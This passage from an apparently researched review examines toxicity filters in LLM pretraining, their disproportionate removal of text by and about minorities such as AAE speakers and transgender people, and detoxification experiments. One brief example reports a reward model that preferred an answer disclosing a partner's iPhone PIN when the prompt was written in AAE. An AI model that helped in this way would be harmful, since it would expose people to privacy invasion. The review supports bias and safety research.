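Stranisci and colleagues calculated these percentages on 72,659 sentences that at least one of the four filters had already flagged, not on ordinary web text. The word list's rate of 76.8% therefore means that it accounts for most of the flags on transgender mentions, not that it would remove three quarters of all sentences about transgender people.

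Rates within such a set can differ greatly from rates in the whole corpus. In the earlier seven-filter comparison, the C4 list, Hatebase and the Dolma classifier together removed about 3.0% of mentions of Western men and 5.6% of mentions of Western women, if no two of them flagged the same mention. The C4 list removed mentions of women 1.8 times as often as mentions of men. Among only the flagged mentions, however, the list would account for 77% of the men's and 75% of the women's, and the difference would disappear. Selecting text this way could also create a difference that does not exist in the corpus. The seven-filter comparison supports the audit's finding about women because it started from unselected text, but it did not report on transgender people.

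The published rates also don't quite fit the description of the set. If every sentence had triggered at least one of the four filters, the filters' rates would add up to at least 100% for each group, but they add up to only 77% for cisgender people and 77% for men. The table may include some sentences that no filter flagged, or a threshold may have changed after the set was chosen.

The guardrails may be flagging sexual content more than mentions of the groups themselves. The word list, which is largely sexual vocabulary, flagged transgender mentions 1.58 times as often as cisgender ones, and the ratio for Qwen3Guard was 1.57. Qwen3Guard would be expected to show such a disparity if it mostly flags sexual text and transgender people appear more often in the sexual part of this set. In that case, the audit would partly measure how often pornographic websites use words for transgender people.

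Sexual content could also explain the extreme rates for Central America. A word list cannot flag a sentence for the word "Honduran" unless that word is on the list, so nearly all of these sentences must contain a listed word. They may come largely from pornographic or escort websites that sort their pages by nationality. This is more plausible because the audit used United Nations regions, which place Mexico in Central America. Many of the sentences may also be near-copies of each other, since two guardrails and a word list rarely agree on more than 95% of a varied set of sentences. The audit's confidence intervals treat each sentence as independent, so hundreds of copies of one advert would make the evidence look stronger than it is. Reading a sample and removing duplicates would show whether these explanations are right. Until someone does this, the rates are poor evidence of bias against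 Central Americans.

For the audit, two linguistics students, a man and a woman, read 500 sentences and decided whether they would remove each one. They would have kept 88.5% of the text that the filters flagged and 91.3% of the text that the guardrails flagged. Their most common reason for keeping a sentence was that it contained practical information. For example, the Dolma classifier had flagged a description of how doctors examine warts.

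Those percentages are probably too high for flagged text in general. The researchers chose many sentences on which the systems disagreed, and a flag is more likely to be a mistake when other systems disagree with it. The students also applied a permissive standard. They wanted to keep 22 sentences, including an advert for call girls, to preserve sex workers' visibility, but marked 41 others for removal because those sentences treated sex workers as commodities. Many developers would remove both kinds.

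The two students agreed on 85% of the sentences, with a kappa of 0.46. If they were about equally strict, both chose removal for roughly 9% of the sentences, and only one did for another 15%. About 91% of the sentences would then be worth keeping if removal requires both votes, and 76% if it requires only one. The audit gives good reason to think that these systems often flag text that some readers would keep, but two students are too few to establish how often.

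### Mentions of a group, speech by a group and hatred of a group

The audit and the seven-filter comparison count mentions of groups, while the dialect figures for C4 are an attempt to measure how much text by members of a group the filter removes. Dialect is an imperfect guide to authorship, because many people write AAE only some of the time and companies imitate it in adverts. None of the studies measures how much hatred of each group a filter removes, although removing hatred is the main reason to use one.

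A filter can be good at keeping harmless text about a group but bad at removing abuse of that group, or the reverse. Hatebase flagged mentions of transgender people less often than mentions of cisgender people. Stranisci and colleagues explain that its list contains no slurs aimed at transgender people. It would therefore also miss abuse that uses those slurs. A filter that removes every page containing a slur removes some hatred of a group, but it also removes pages where members of the group use the word among themselves.

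The share of documents mentioning a group that a filter removes doesn't show how many of the removed documents were hateful. Suppose 1,000 documents mention a group and 50 of them are hateful. Two filters that each remove 100 of these documents have the same removal rate, even if one removes all 50 hateful documents and the other removes none.

| | Filter A | Filter B |
|---|---|---|
| Hateful documents removed | 40 | 10 |
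| Harmless documents removed | 60 | 90 |
| Hateful share of what remains | 1.1% | 4.4% |

Filter A cuts the hateful share of the corpus from 5% to 1.1%, while filter B barely changes it and removes more harmless text. To tell the two filters apart, a researcher needs people to read samples of both the removed and the remaining documents. Those readers would also have to distinguish hateful text from text that quotes it to condemn it, which many classifiers fail to do.

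### Fixed thresholds and fixed percentages

The choice of threshold also changes whose text a filter removes. For Dolma, Soldaini and colleagues trained one classifier for hate and another for sexual and other "not safe for work" content, and removed individual sentences that scored above a threshold. A threshold of 0.4 removed between 5.5% and 7.3% of the text, and a threshold of 0.0004 removed between 29.1% and 34.9%. Models trained on the more strictly filtered text generally did better on benchmark tasks, but the developers chose 0.4 to keep enough text to reach their target size.

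*Apertus* removes the 5% of documents with the highest toxicity scores in each language, rather than all documents above a fixed score. Suppose a fixed threshold of 0.5 would remove 2% of the documents in one language and 10% in another. The 5% rule would remove more documents from the first language, including some that score below 0.5, and would keep half of the documents that score above 0.5 in the second.

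Which rule is better depends on why the scores differ. If the second language contains more abuse, the 5% rule leaves too much of it in the corpus. If the classifier merely gives that language higher scores, as Perspective does with German, the 5% rule corrects the error, because adding the same amount to every German document's score does not change which documents are in the top 5%.

Dialects within a language get no such protection, because all English documents share one ranking. If AAE made up 1% of the English documents and the classifier scored all of them very high, they could all fall within the 5% that the rule removes. A separate 5% limit for each dialect would solve this only if the developers could identify dialects reliably, and the native speakers' judgments of C4 suggest that they can't yet.

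The *Apertus* filter also has a narrower reach than one might infer from the 5% figure. It was applied to only nine of the corpus's 1,811 languages, and not to code or mathematics. The developers also exempted two English collections, FineWeb-Edu and DCLM-Edu, because they considered selection for educational value sufficient filtering. One of these collections was the main source of English web text for 8 of the 15 trillion tokens used to train the larger model, so most of the English web text in that portion never went through the toxicity filter.

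Text selected for its educational value may well contain little abuse, but the seven-filter comparison shows that this needs checking. Selecting for educational value can also remove more of a dialect than a toxicity filter does. Deas and colleagues found that the dialect model labelled 0.03% of the documents in FineWeb as AAE, but only 0.0009% of those in FineWeb-Edu. The drop does not prove bias, because textbooks and encyclopedias contain little informal speech. Still, a developer who checks only the toxicity filter could miss the step that removes most of the AAE.

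### What developers disclose

Few developers publish enough for outsiders to make such checks. Stranisci and Hardmeier surveyed 55 technical reports and found that recent ones tend to disclose less about filtering than those from a few years earlier. They list ten models, including GPT-4, DeepSeek-V3 and Mixtral, whose reports mention no strategy for filtering harmful text from pretraining data. Google's report on Gemma covers the subject in a short paragraph mentioning "heuristics and model-based classifiers". Dolma is a rare exception because its developers released their tools and tested their toxicity classifier on different varieties of English.

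The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) from Reflection, an American developer of openly released models, describes safety filtering in far less detail than quality filtering. The section on safety filtering states that the company removed "not safe for work" content and personal information from the training data, but does not name a classifier or a threshold, or report how much text the filter removed. The account of quality filtering includes the number of tokens left after each step and several tests of the company's own quality classifier.

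Reflection tested a standard set of quality rules on the kind of text it valued most, the web text on mathematics, code and science that its own filters had kept. The rules would have removed between 80% and 88% of the tokens in each field. Reflection's section on safety filtering reports no comparable test for any dialect or social group.

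## Do filtering and detoxification make a model less harmful?

Filtering the training data and detoxifying the trained model both reduce how much abuse a language model writes, and human raters broadly confirm the improvement measured by toxicity classifiers. But both often make the model worse at recognising abuse and at predicting harmless text by or about minorities. Which effect matters more depends on how the model is used. A model that writes bedtime stories mainly has to avoid abuse, while one that helps moderate a forum has to recognise abuse and understand posts from all the forum's users.

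The most detailed experiments date from 2021 to 2023 and used small models trained only to continue text. Developers now usually align their models, which means training them further after pretraining to be helpful and avoid harm. Later studies of aligned models mostly use other measures, so the older results are good evidence about how filtering works but weaker evidence about the models people use today.

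### Toxicity scores fall as the filter gets stricter

Welbl and colleagues tested filtering on C4 with a 1.4-billion-parameter model. The table gives the model's probability of toxicity at each Perspective threshold and its loss, which measures how badly it predicts text, on C4 documents with low and high toxicity scores.

| Threshold | Documents kept | Toxic prompts | Non-toxic prompts | Loss, documents scoring below 0.1 | Loss, documents scoring 0.5 or more |
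|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 100% | 0.87 | 0.44 | 2.30 | 2.62 |
| 0.2 | 85% | 0.63 | 0.28 | 2.33 | 3.16 |
| 0.1 | 57% | 0.56 | 0.20 | 2.32 | 3.28 |
| 0.05 | 22% | 0.41 | 0.17 | 2.47 | 3.52 |

The mildest filter achieved about half of the total reduction in toxicity on toxic prompts and barely increased loss on clean text. The strictest filter achieved the full reduction but discarded most of the corpus.

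The fall from 0.87 to 0.41 probably understates how much the average continuation improved. If every continuation had the same independent risk of being toxic, that risk would have fallen from about 7.8% to about 2.1%, or by almost three quarters.

An easier method did even better on this measure. Welbl and colleagues left the training data alone and used a separate classifier to check the model's output, sampling up to four continuations until one scored as clean. The probability of toxicity fell to 0.31 on toxic prompts and 0.05 on non-toxic ones. They also tested PPLM, a steering method guided by a toxicity classifier. PPLM alone lowered the probability only to 0.76 on toxic prompts, but combining it with the output check and the strictest data filter lowered it to 0.08.

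Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023), in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, also filtered C4 with Perspective, and tested what else the filters changed. Their models had 1.5 billion parameters. One filter instead removed the documents with the lowest toxicity scores. The table shows percentage changes from a model trained on unfiltered data. The researchers scored the models' output with Perspective, and fine-tuned each model before testing it on recognising toxicity and answering questions.

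| Filter on C4 | Data kept | Toxic generation | Toxicity recognition | Question answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse, removes scores below 0.06 | 92% | +15.6 | +1.4 | +1.7 |
| Removes scores above 0.95 | 98% | 0.0 | −0.7 | +0.2 |
| Removes scores above 0.9 | 95% | −9.0 | −0.9 | −0.7 |
| Removes scores above 0.7 | 86% | −23.8 | −1.6 | −1.2 |
| Removes scores above 0.5 | 76% | −35.0 | −1.8 | −2.0 |
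| Removes scores above 0.3 | 61% | −52.1 | −5.2 | −2.7 |

Circular evaluation can't explain the whole reduction. Longpre and colleagues also tried the word list from the original C4, which doesn't involve Perspective, and it cut toxic generation by 25.6%. On the Pile, a corpus drawn from 22 sources, the word list cut toxic generation by 28.0%, nearly as much as the strictest Perspective filter (31.1%).

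The thresholds in the two studies are not comparable, even though both used Perspective on C4. Welbl and colleagues started from the usual C4, already filtered with the word list, while Longpre and colleagues started from a version without that filter. The word list alone keeps about 79% of the data. Welbl and colleagues kept 85% of that with a threshold of 0.2, which leaves roughly 67% of the original. Longpre and colleagues kept only 61% with the looser threshold of 0.3. Some of this discrepancy may come from Jigsaw's unannounced retraining of Perspective or from differences in how the two teams scored long documents. A developer who copies a threshold from either paper can't expect to remove the same share of text.

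### Human raters agree, up to a point

Welbl and colleagues had 49 annotators judge 300 continuations from each model, and asked whether each continuation added to the toxicity of its prompt. They oversampled continuations with high Perspective scores, then reweighted the results to correct for this. Across the detoxification methods, average human toxicity ratings mostly fell along with Perspective's scores. This is the best evidence that filtering reduces the toxicity people perceive, not only the classifier's score.

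Human ratings no longer matched the toxicity scores when those scores were highest. After strong detoxification, human raters judged most continuations that scored above 0.75 to be harmless. Among the most strictly filtered model's outputs that scored above 0.5, 30.2% contained the word "gay".

Successful detoxification would increase the share of flagged outputs that are false positives, even if the classifier's error rates stayed the same. Suppose a classifier catches 80% of toxic outputs and wrongly flags 2% of harmless ones. If 8% of a model's outputs are toxic, about 22% of the flags are false. If detoxification reduces the toxic share to 1%, about 71% of the flags are false. The measured toxicity rate falls from 8.2% to 2.8%, about a threefold drop, while the true rate falls eightfold.

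Continuing to optimise the score becomes risky once most flagged outputs are harmless, because the easiest way to lower it further is to make the model stop writing harmless sentences that the classifier flags, such as those with the word "gay". Welbl and colleagues conclude that it is unclear whether lowering the score further would make the model less toxic to human readers.

Human and automatic toxicity scores also differed on dialect. When prompted with tweets in African American English (AAE), the unfiltered model had an automatically scored probability of toxicity of 0.72, compared with 0.59 for tweets in White-aligned English. Human raters found almost no difference, with average toxicity ratings of 0.11 and 0.10. Welbl and colleagues take this as a warning about relying on automatic scores.

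But the human test was probably too small to be conclusive. It covered 100 continuations for each model and dialect, and the standard errors imply a margin of error of about ±9 percentage points on the difference between the dialects. If all continuations within a dialect carried the same risk, the automatic figures would correspond to average risks of about 5.0% and 3.5%, a gap that the human ratings could easily have missed.

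The test was also barely large enough to confirm that filtering helped on these prompts. Average human toxicity fell from 0.11 to 0.02 for AAE and from 0.10 to 0.04 for White-aligned English, and both drops are slightly less than twice their standard errors.

The annotators' instructions did not mention dialect, so some annotators may not have recognised reclaimed slurs. Welbl and colleagues defend this choice by arguing that a language model has no identity and therefore shouldn't use such words. Their argument is reasonable for a customer-service bot but less convincing for a model that helps a Black novelist write dialogue, and the researchers accept that their approach would be wrong for some applications.

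### The cost in recognising toxicity

Strict filtering made models worse at recognising toxic language. Welbl and colleagues trained toxicity classifiers on the internal activations of their models. The F1 score, which reflects both missed abuse and false alarms, was 0.73 with the most strictly filtered model and 0.78 with the unfiltered one.

How serious this loss looks depends on the test. The 5.2% drop that Longpre and colleagues found with their strictest filter is an average over four tests. Scores fell by only 0.9 points on ToxiGen and 1.8 on a dataset of offensive posts, but by 6.9 and 8.6 points on two rounds of DynaHate, whose adversarial examples are designed to be hard for classifiers. A developer who tested only on ToxiGen would conclude that filtering had done almost no damage. The large drops also appeared in only one corpus. On the Pile, the same filter lowered each DynaHate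 score by about three points.

Longpre and colleagues trained one model per setting because each was expensive, so some of the differences may be due to chance. Two of their tables allow a rough check on this, because both include a model trained on the full C4 dataset. Its score on the offensive posts is 91.2 in one table and 93.1 in the other. The inverse filter scores 93.2, which is 2 points above the first figure but only 0.1 above the second. Averaged over the four tests, however, the inverse filter beats the full-C4 model's average in both tables by more than a point, so the general finding is more secure than the result on any single test.

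Longpre and colleagues raise the possibility that toxicity filtering may have hurt question answering because it left less text to learn from, but their experiments with quality filters are evidence against this. Removing the 27% of C4 that scored lowest for quality improved question answering by 1.2%, while removing the most toxic 24% reduced it by 2.0%. Documents with high toxicity scores were longer than average and scored higher for quality, so a toxicity filter seems to discard useful writing along with the abuse.

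Wang, Finlayson and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of exposure more directly in *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data*. They continued training the 1-billion-parameter model OLMo on 4 billion tokens, about 5% of which came from Reddit posts that had failed the toxicity filter for Dolma. Models trained on all the text recognised toxicity better than the original model but also wrote more of it. Training only on the harmless sentences from these posts did not improve recognition, so the gain came from the toxic sentences rather than Reddit's style or subjects.

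They then trained models to predict the harmless sentences but not the toxic ones, which remained visible as context. These models recognised toxicity better than those trained to predict everything, and their output was much less toxic. The advantage remained after the researchers trained all the models to follow instructions. So a developer may not have to choose between a model that recognises abuse and one that avoids producing it. But the recognition test, the classifier that sorted the Reddit sentences, and Perspective, which scored the output, all depend on labels that Jigsaw collected, so the result provides little evidence about abuse that Jigsaw's raters missed.

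*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) suggests why a filtered model has difficulty recognising toxicity. A model can treat a medical term it has never seen as unfamiliar, but a model trained without abuse has still seen most of the words that abuse contains, only in harmless contexts. It therefore cannot rely on unfamiliar words to identify abuse. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025) argues for adding toxic text, on the grounds that knowledge of toxicity makes a model easier to detoxify later.

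### The cost in text by and about minorities

Loss and perplexity show which text a model predicts less well after filtering. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss per token. The strictest filter that Welbl and colleagues used raised loss by 0.17 on documents with low toxicity scores, which means 19% higher perplexity. On documents with high scores, it raised loss by 0.90 and perplexity by a factor of about 2.5.

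Filtering is partly meant to raise a model's loss on toxic documents, since a model that predicts abuse poorly is also less likely to write it. But the documents counted as toxic are those that Perspective flags, and they will include some harmless text. Tests on text chosen by topic or dialect are therefore more useful for finding unintended damage.

Welbl and colleagues tested the models by topic on Wikipedia sentences. The unfiltered model predicted sentences about female and male actors almost equally well, with losses of 3.414 and 3.412. After filtering, loss rose more for sentences about women. Among ethnic groups, the unfiltered model did best on text about Hispanic Americans, but filtering worsened its predictions of that text the most. Filtering can evidently disadvantage groups that the unfiltered model did not.

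Filtering raised the loss on both AAE and White-aligned tweets, but more on AAE, which widened an existing gap. The unfiltered model had a loss of 5.53 on AAE tweets and 4.77 on White-aligned ones, so its perplexity was already about twice as high on AAE. Some of the widening may come from the amount of text removed, because any large cut could raise the loss more on a dialect that is rare in the corpus. The comparison lacks a model trained on a random 22% of C4, which would have separated the effect of how much text was removed from the effect of which text was removed.

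The most strictly filtered model had roughly the same loss as an unfiltered model a third of its size, and filtering reduced its accuracy at predicting the last word of a passage from 50.1% to 34.9%. Yet human raters found its continuations about as grammatical, comprehensible and consistent with the prompt as those of the model trained without filtering. Welbl and colleagues did not report these ratings by dialect.

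Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, compared quality by dialect. They applied four detoxification methods to GPT-2: PPLM, further training on non-toxic text (DAPT), filtering that keeps the least toxic of ten continuations, and GeDi, which combines the model's word probabilities with those of a smaller model trained on labelled comments.

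All four methods rely on toxicity labels from Civil Comments, so they can inherit the errors in those labels. PPLM raised perplexity by a factor of 2.1 on harmless White-aligned tweets and 4.3 on harmless tweets that mention minorities. The real disparity may be larger, because the researchers used Perspective to exclude toxic tweets from the second group. That would also have excluded harmless tweets that Perspective wrongly flags, the ones a detoxified model is most likely to handle badly.

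For the human evaluation, Xu and colleagues prompted the models with the first halves of 50 AAE tweets and 50 White-aligned tweets. Three crowd workers compared each detoxified continuation with one by the original GPT-2. They found all four methods less toxic than GPT-2 but all except DAPT less fluent, and quality was consistently worse for AAE prompts. GeDi did especially badly at staying on topic, and workers preferred its continuations on that criterion only half as often for AAE prompts as for White-aligned ones. One AAE prompt described confronting a man who was disrespecting a woman, and GeDi continued it with "Mine uh unlimited number of vistors u".

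This is important support for the perplexity results, because perplexity can mislead in both directions. At its default strength, GeDi gives some words so little probability that perplexity becomes nearly infinite, even though the model can still write text. Xu and colleagues therefore used a much lower strength for their main perplexity comparison. When they varied the strength, the ratio of perplexity on AAE to perplexity on White-aligned English rose from about 3 to almost 400. A ratio that extreme probably reflects the large effect of a few near-impossible words on perplexity more than how much worse the writing gets.

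Perplexity can also miss severe damage. Output filtering leaves it unchanged because the underlying model still assigns the same probabilities. Even when researchers calculate the probabilities of the combined system, the effect is small. Welbl and colleagues prove that if a filter accepts any given text with a probability of at least *ε*, the loss per token on a text of *n* tokens can rise by no more than

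$$\frac{-\ln \varepsilon}{n}$$

A large gap in loss between groups is evidence of bias, but a filtered system can also be biased when the gap is small. This is because filtering can reduce the probability of a text by at most a factor of *ε*, and the loss spreads this reduction over all the text's tokens. If a filter rejects 99 of every 100 outputs about female actors, the system will almost never write a text about one of them, but the loss on such a text of 100 tokens will rise by at most 0.046 per token.

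### What researchers have found in aligned models

Alignment could repair this damage or add to it. *The Root Shapes the Fruit* (Ovalle, Zettlemoyer and colleagues, 2024) studied bias against transgender, non-binary and other gender-diverse people in 16 versions of Llama and Pythia. It compared each pretrained model with versions further trained with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), direct preference optimisation (DPO), or both. SFT teaches a model to imitate good answers, and the preference data used for DPO was meant to make the models helpful and harmless.

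In the first test, the models continued sentences in which a person has a particular gender identity or comes out as having it. A classifier then judged whether each continuation showed positive, neutral or negative regard. Each gap in the table is the percentage of continuations that were negative for gender-diverse identities minus the percentage for binary ones.

The last two columns come from a second test, which uses stigmatising sentences such as the claim that a group is unfit for professional work. They show how often DPO favoured the version about gender-diverse people over the one about people with binary identities. A figure of 50% would mean no preference.

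| Model | Regard gap, pretrained | Regard gap, SFT | Regard gap, DPO | Regard gap, SFT and DPO | Stigma chosen, DPO | Stigma chosen, SFT and DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 2.8B | 14.7 | 14.6 | 10.9 | 14.7 | 57.7% | 50.7% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 11.3 | 12.5 | 8.0 | 15.5 | 71.6% | 61.0% |
| Llama 7B | 7.0 | 10.2 | 6.8 | 13.6 | 83.5% | 77.7% |
| Llama 13B | 3.9 | 12.3 | 9.5 | 13.1 | 74.4% | 91.5% |

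Alignment did not reliably reduce the bias. DPO alone clearly narrowed the regard gap in the two Pythia models, hardly changed it in Llama 7B, and more than doubled it in Llama 13B. SFT and DPO together widened the gap, compared with the pretrained model, in three of the four models.

The two tests give different results on whether SFT before DPO makes bias worse. Measured by regard, it does in all four models, but measured by the choice of stigmatising sentences, it makes three of them better. The second test measures only how DPO changed the model's preferences relative to its starting point. If SFT has already introduced a bias and DPO preserves it, the result will be close to 50%, so a low figure on this test doesn't mean the finished model is unbiased.

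Negative regard also differs from toxicity. In one example, the pretrained Llama 13B wrote that a bigender person's transition was slow but important. After DPO, the model wrote that the person feared being fired if their bosses found out. The classifier rated the second continuation far more negative, but a reader might see it as a sympathetic account of discrimination. A model that writes such stories much more often about gender-diverse people portrays them unequally without necessarily insulting them, and a toxicity score could easily miss the difference.

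In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested reward models on AAE. These models learn from human preferences and then score answers while another model is being aligned. The researchers used rules to translate 1,843 prompts and their paired answers into AAE, then checked whether 17 reward models still preferred the better answer. All 17 were less accurate in AAE, by four percentage points on average. When a user asked for a partner's iPhone PIN, one model preferred a refusal in standard English but preferred an answer that gave a PIN in AAE.

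Most of these errors concern helpfulness and safety in general, not toxicity. The reward models also scored the AAE answers lower than the originals, but the translations may partly explain this, since AAE-speaking students had rated text from one of the translation tools as only moderately natural. On pairs of texts written or translated by people, six reward models scored White-aligned English higher, nine scored AAE higher and two showed no clear difference. The evidence that reward models are less accurate on AAE is therefore stronger than the evidence that they are biased towards giving it lower scores.

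One result points the other way. *Disparities in LLM Reasoning Accuracy and Explanations* (2025) compares the standard Llama 3.1 8B with an "uncensored" version that lacks its safeguards. In the uncensored version, accuracy on AAE questions fell by only 1%, but a readability score for the explanations rose by 11%, meaning that the model used simpler language. The paper suggests that safeguards may make a model less likely to adjust its style to a user's dialect. But removing them widens the gap between dialects only if answers to the same questions in standard English changed less.

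Alignment has not eliminated toxic output. *Cleansing the Artificial Mind* (2026) reports that four instruction-tuned Llama and Qwen models gave toxic responses to between 34% and 40% of prompts from ToxiGen. The prompts were a stress test, so these rates don't describe ordinary use. Some new work, such as *Test-Time Detoxification without Training or Learning Anything* (2026), tests only models without safety alignment and still measures success with Perspective and perplexity, much as researchers did in 2021.

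None of these experiments pretrains one model on filtered data and another on unfiltered data, aligns both, and has people rate the toxicity of their output. The instruction-tuned models of Wang and colleagues come closest, but they differ only in the last part of their pretraining, and Perspective, not people, rated their output.

### Rewriting toxic text instead of deleting it

Rewriting can remove abuse from a text while keeping the information around it. In *Detoxification for LLM*, Shao, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe a three-step procedure. First, they instruct a language model to rewrite a toxic text without changing its meaning. As it writes, a smaller model trained on hate speech helps identify the words most typical of such speech, and the procedure makes these words less likely. Finally, the researchers generate several versions and choose one based on both its similarity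 to the original and its toxicity score from Detoxify.

They rewrote a collection of hate speech in this way, fine-tuned four existing models on the result, and had the models continue statements from ToxiGen. Detoxify also scored these continuations. For GPT2-XL, the probability of toxicity fell from 0.54 to 0.18 on the kinds of hatred that the rewritten text covered. The starting point of 0.42 in the abstract is the score of the best competing methods, not of the untreated model. On statements about disability, which the rewritten text did not cover, the probability fell from 0.40 to 0.19.

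Detoxify both selected the rewritten texts and scored the models, so the evaluation could be circular. The researchers' own tests suggest that this isn't the main reason measured toxicity fell. When they left out the step that uses Detoxify, the probability of toxicity still fell to 0.26, compared with 0.48 for rewriting by instruction alone. Most of the reduction came from suppressing words typical of hate speech. However, the final output was scored only by Detoxify, and the researchers acknowledge that they did not systematically have people assess the quality of the text.

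The models' output also became more repetitive, which may account for part of the improvement. The ratio of distinct three-word sequences to length in GPT2-XL's continuations fell from 0.46 to 0.22. If 25 continuations are more alike, they offer fewer independent chances for one of them to be toxic. If each has a 3% risk of being toxic, the chance that at least one of 25 independent continuations is toxic is 53%. If they are so similar that they behave like 12, the chance is 31%, even though the average continuation is equally toxic. Averaging the toxicity scores of all continuations would avoid this problem.

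Other side effects varied by model. Perplexity rose from 17.5 to 21.5 for GPT2-XL and from 7.5 to 18.4 for LLaMA2-7B. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, fell by about one point from 32% for GPT2-XL and by four points from 39% for Falcon-7B. Guessing gives 25%, so GPT2-XL's score had little room to fall.

Shao and colleagues argue that developers could use the rewritten text for pretraining, but they tested it only for fine-tuning, and their source text was largely hate speech. In a pretraining corpus, most documents that a classifier flags at a low threshold may be harmless. Rewriting a harmless AAE post to remove its "toxicity" could turn it into standard English, so the corpus would lose an example of the dialect even though the post remained.

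*Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026) compares rewriting with deletion during pretraining, using small models and a corpus in which 3.39% of sentences were toxic or hateful. Having Llama-3.3-70B rewrite these sentences slightly improved performance but barely reduced the models' bias. Deleting them reduced bias significantly but slightly harmed performance. Deleting the same number of non-toxic sentences harmed performance as much but did not reduce bias as much, so the benefit came from removing toxic text rather than from shrinking the corpus. The paper suggests that the rewritten sentences may have introduced Llama's own biases. Deletion looks better than rewriting for reducing social bias, but the study did not measure toxic output, and the models were tiny.

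### Which conclusions hold under all four measures

Several measures indicate that strict filtering weakens a pretrained model's grasp of abusive language. The filtered model writes less of it, according to both Perspective and human raters, is worse at detecting it, and has higher loss on it. Whether this makes the model less harmful depends on its use, because a weaker grasp of abuse is an advantage for writing stories but a drawback for moderating content.

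The evidence that detoxification harms minorities comes from two of the measures. Methods that change how a finished model writes do more damage on African American English (AAE), judging by both perplexity and human ratings of quality. The evidence that filtering the training data also does more damage on AAE comes only from loss. Such damage from filtering is plausible, given what toxicity filters are known to remove, but nobody in these experiments asked AAE speakers whether a model trained on filtered data served them worse.

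Some conclusions depend on the automatic score alone. One is that AAE prompts lead to more toxic continuations, which a small human study neither confirmed nor ruled out. Another is that Shao and colleagues' rewriting procedure outperforms earlier detoxification methods. The score in that comparison came from a single classifier, which had also helped select the training text. The least secure conclusion is that a heavily detoxified model becomes safer each time its score falls further. Human raters found most of such a model's remaining high-scoring outputs harmless, so a developer who keeps lowering the score may mostly be teaching the model to avoid harmless subjects.

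## Can adding toxic text to the training data make a model easier to detoxify?

In one experiment with small models, it did. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) added posts from the forum 4chan to the pretraining data. The resulting models wrote more toxic text at first, but after steering or preference training they scored as less toxic than models trained on clean text alone. All of those toxicity scores came from Perspective, and nobody rated the output by hand. No one appears to have repeated the experiment.

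### Why a rare concept might be hard to remove

A language model represents text as long lists of numbers called activations. Many concepts seem to correspond to directions in the space of these numbers. A model has more concepts to represent than it has dimensions, so the directions can't all be at right angles to each other, and some overlap.

Overlap matters for steering. Let *v* be the direction for toxicity and *u* the direction for some other concept, both of length 1. If a developer shifts the activations *h* by an amount *α* away from toxicity, the reading for the other concept changes too:

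$$(h - \alpha v)\cdot u = h\cdot u - \alpha\,(v\cdot u)$$

If *v·u* is 0.8, removing one unit of toxicity also removes 0.8 units of the other concept. Li and colleagues suspected that a model trained on very little toxic text never develops a separate direction for toxicity, so steering it away from toxicity also damages unrelated abilities. Training on more toxic text might then reduce this damage.

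They measure the overlap of concept *i* as its entanglement, the largest absolute cosine similarity between its direction and any other:

$$E_i = \max_{j \neq i} |v_i \cdot v_j|$$

A direction's entanglement is 0 if it is at right angles to all the others and 1 if it points the same way as another or exactly opposite to it. If three directions lie along evenly spaced lines in a plane, 60 degrees apart, each has an entanglement of 0.5. If two of the lines are instead 20 degrees apart and the third is 80 degrees from both, the first two directions each have an entanglement of 0.94 and the third has only 0.17.

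The researchers tested the idea on a tiny model with four internal dimensions and 12 features to represent. The features were short sequences of symbols, and three random processes generated four each. The researchers varied how much data one process contributed and trained the model ten times on each mixture. That process's features were highly entangled when it contributed little data, but as its share grew, their entanglement fell towards the average of the other features, about 0.8.

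More data therefore reduced the entanglement of the rare features only to about the level of the common ones. The test also depends on fitting 12 features into four dimensions. Nobody knows how many concepts a real language model represents, so it's unclear how crowded its features are.

### Training on C4 and 4chan

For the main experiment, Li and colleagues trained versions of Olmo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters. They used C4 as the clean text and posts from 4chan's "politically incorrect" board as the toxic text. They kept the amount of C4 constant and raised the share of 4chan text from 0% to 25% in steps of five points, so the total grew from 20.1 to 25.7 billion tokens. They trained two models with different random seeds on each mixture. Based on those totals, the most toxic mixture was about 22% 4chan, so the stated shares may be approximate.

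Holding C4 constant means that a loss of clean text can't explain the results, but it also means that the experiment doesn't quite test filtering. The paper nonetheless presents its findings as a definitive answer on whether to filter. The researchers added concentrated abuse to a corpus that a word list had already filtered, whereas filtering removes flagged text, much of which is harmless. An unfiltered corpus may also contain less abuse than the mixtures that did best here. In the 339-billion-token corpus that *Adding Instructions during Pretraining* describes, only 4.14% of samples scored 0.5 or more on Perspective.

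The researchers then tested how well the models represented toxicity. They fed each model 8,960 ToxiGen statements that people had rated, and recorded the activations of every attention head (a component that draws information from earlier words) at the last token. For each head, they trained a linear classifier, called a probe, to predict the human label from the activations. They used four fifths of the statements for training and the rest to measure accuracy.

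Probes were more accurate on the model with 25% 4chan text than on the clean one, by an average of 0.67 to 1.18 percentage points (95% confidence interval). However, a model's heads all come from the same training run, so they are not independent evidence about the training data. The models also got steadily better at answering whether a statement was toxic as the share of 4chan text rose, consistent with Longpre and colleagues' findings on toxicity recognition.

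Li and colleagues measured entanglement only in the tiny model, so the claim that toxicity is less entangled in the Olmo models is an inference from probe accuracy. An accurate probe does not prove low entanglement, because a direction can separate toxic from harmless text perfectly and still overlap with other concepts. Better recognition also can't fully explain the steering results, since recognition kept improving as the share of 4chan text rose to 25%, while steering worked best at 10%.

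### What steering achieved

The steering method, inference-time intervention, leaves the model's weights unchanged. It selects the 30 attention heads that best distinguish toxic from harmless text and finds a direction for toxicity in each head's activations. Each time the model generates a token, the method shifts those activations away from toxicity. The researchers tried three strengths of this shift.

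Each model continued 3,000 prompts from ToxiGen and 3,000 from RealToxicityPrompts. The table gives Perspective's toxicity scores for the continuations, on a scale from 0 to 100, and the models' loss on ordinary web text. "10%" is the model whose training data included 10% 4chan text.

| Treatment | ToxiGen, clean | ToxiGen, 10% | RealToxicityPrompts, clean | RealToxicityPrompts, 10% | Loss, clean | Loss, 10% |
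|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | 31.2 | 46.1 | 2.60 | 2.62 |
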